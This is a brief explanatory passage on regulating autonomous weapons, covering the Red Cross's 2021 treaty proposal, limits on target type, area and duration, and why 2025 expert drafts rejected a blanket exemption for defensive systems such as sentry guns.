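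In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and any whose effects users can't adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed if states limited them to military objects, restricted where and for how long they operate, kept them away from civilians, and ensured that a person could intervene in time. A ship's gun in open water could meet most of these conditions, though it is doubtful that a person could intervene in time, for the same reason as with Phalanx. The treaty would ban an automatic sentry gun that fires on people, while the American directive would allow it after review.

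The experts' 2025 working drafts had no blanket exemption for defensive weapons. They proposed limits on the type of target, the area and the length of use. Many air defences can operate within such limits because a crew can switch them on for one attack and off again. A blanket exemption would be easy to abuse, since an army will nearly always call its own sentry guns defensive.
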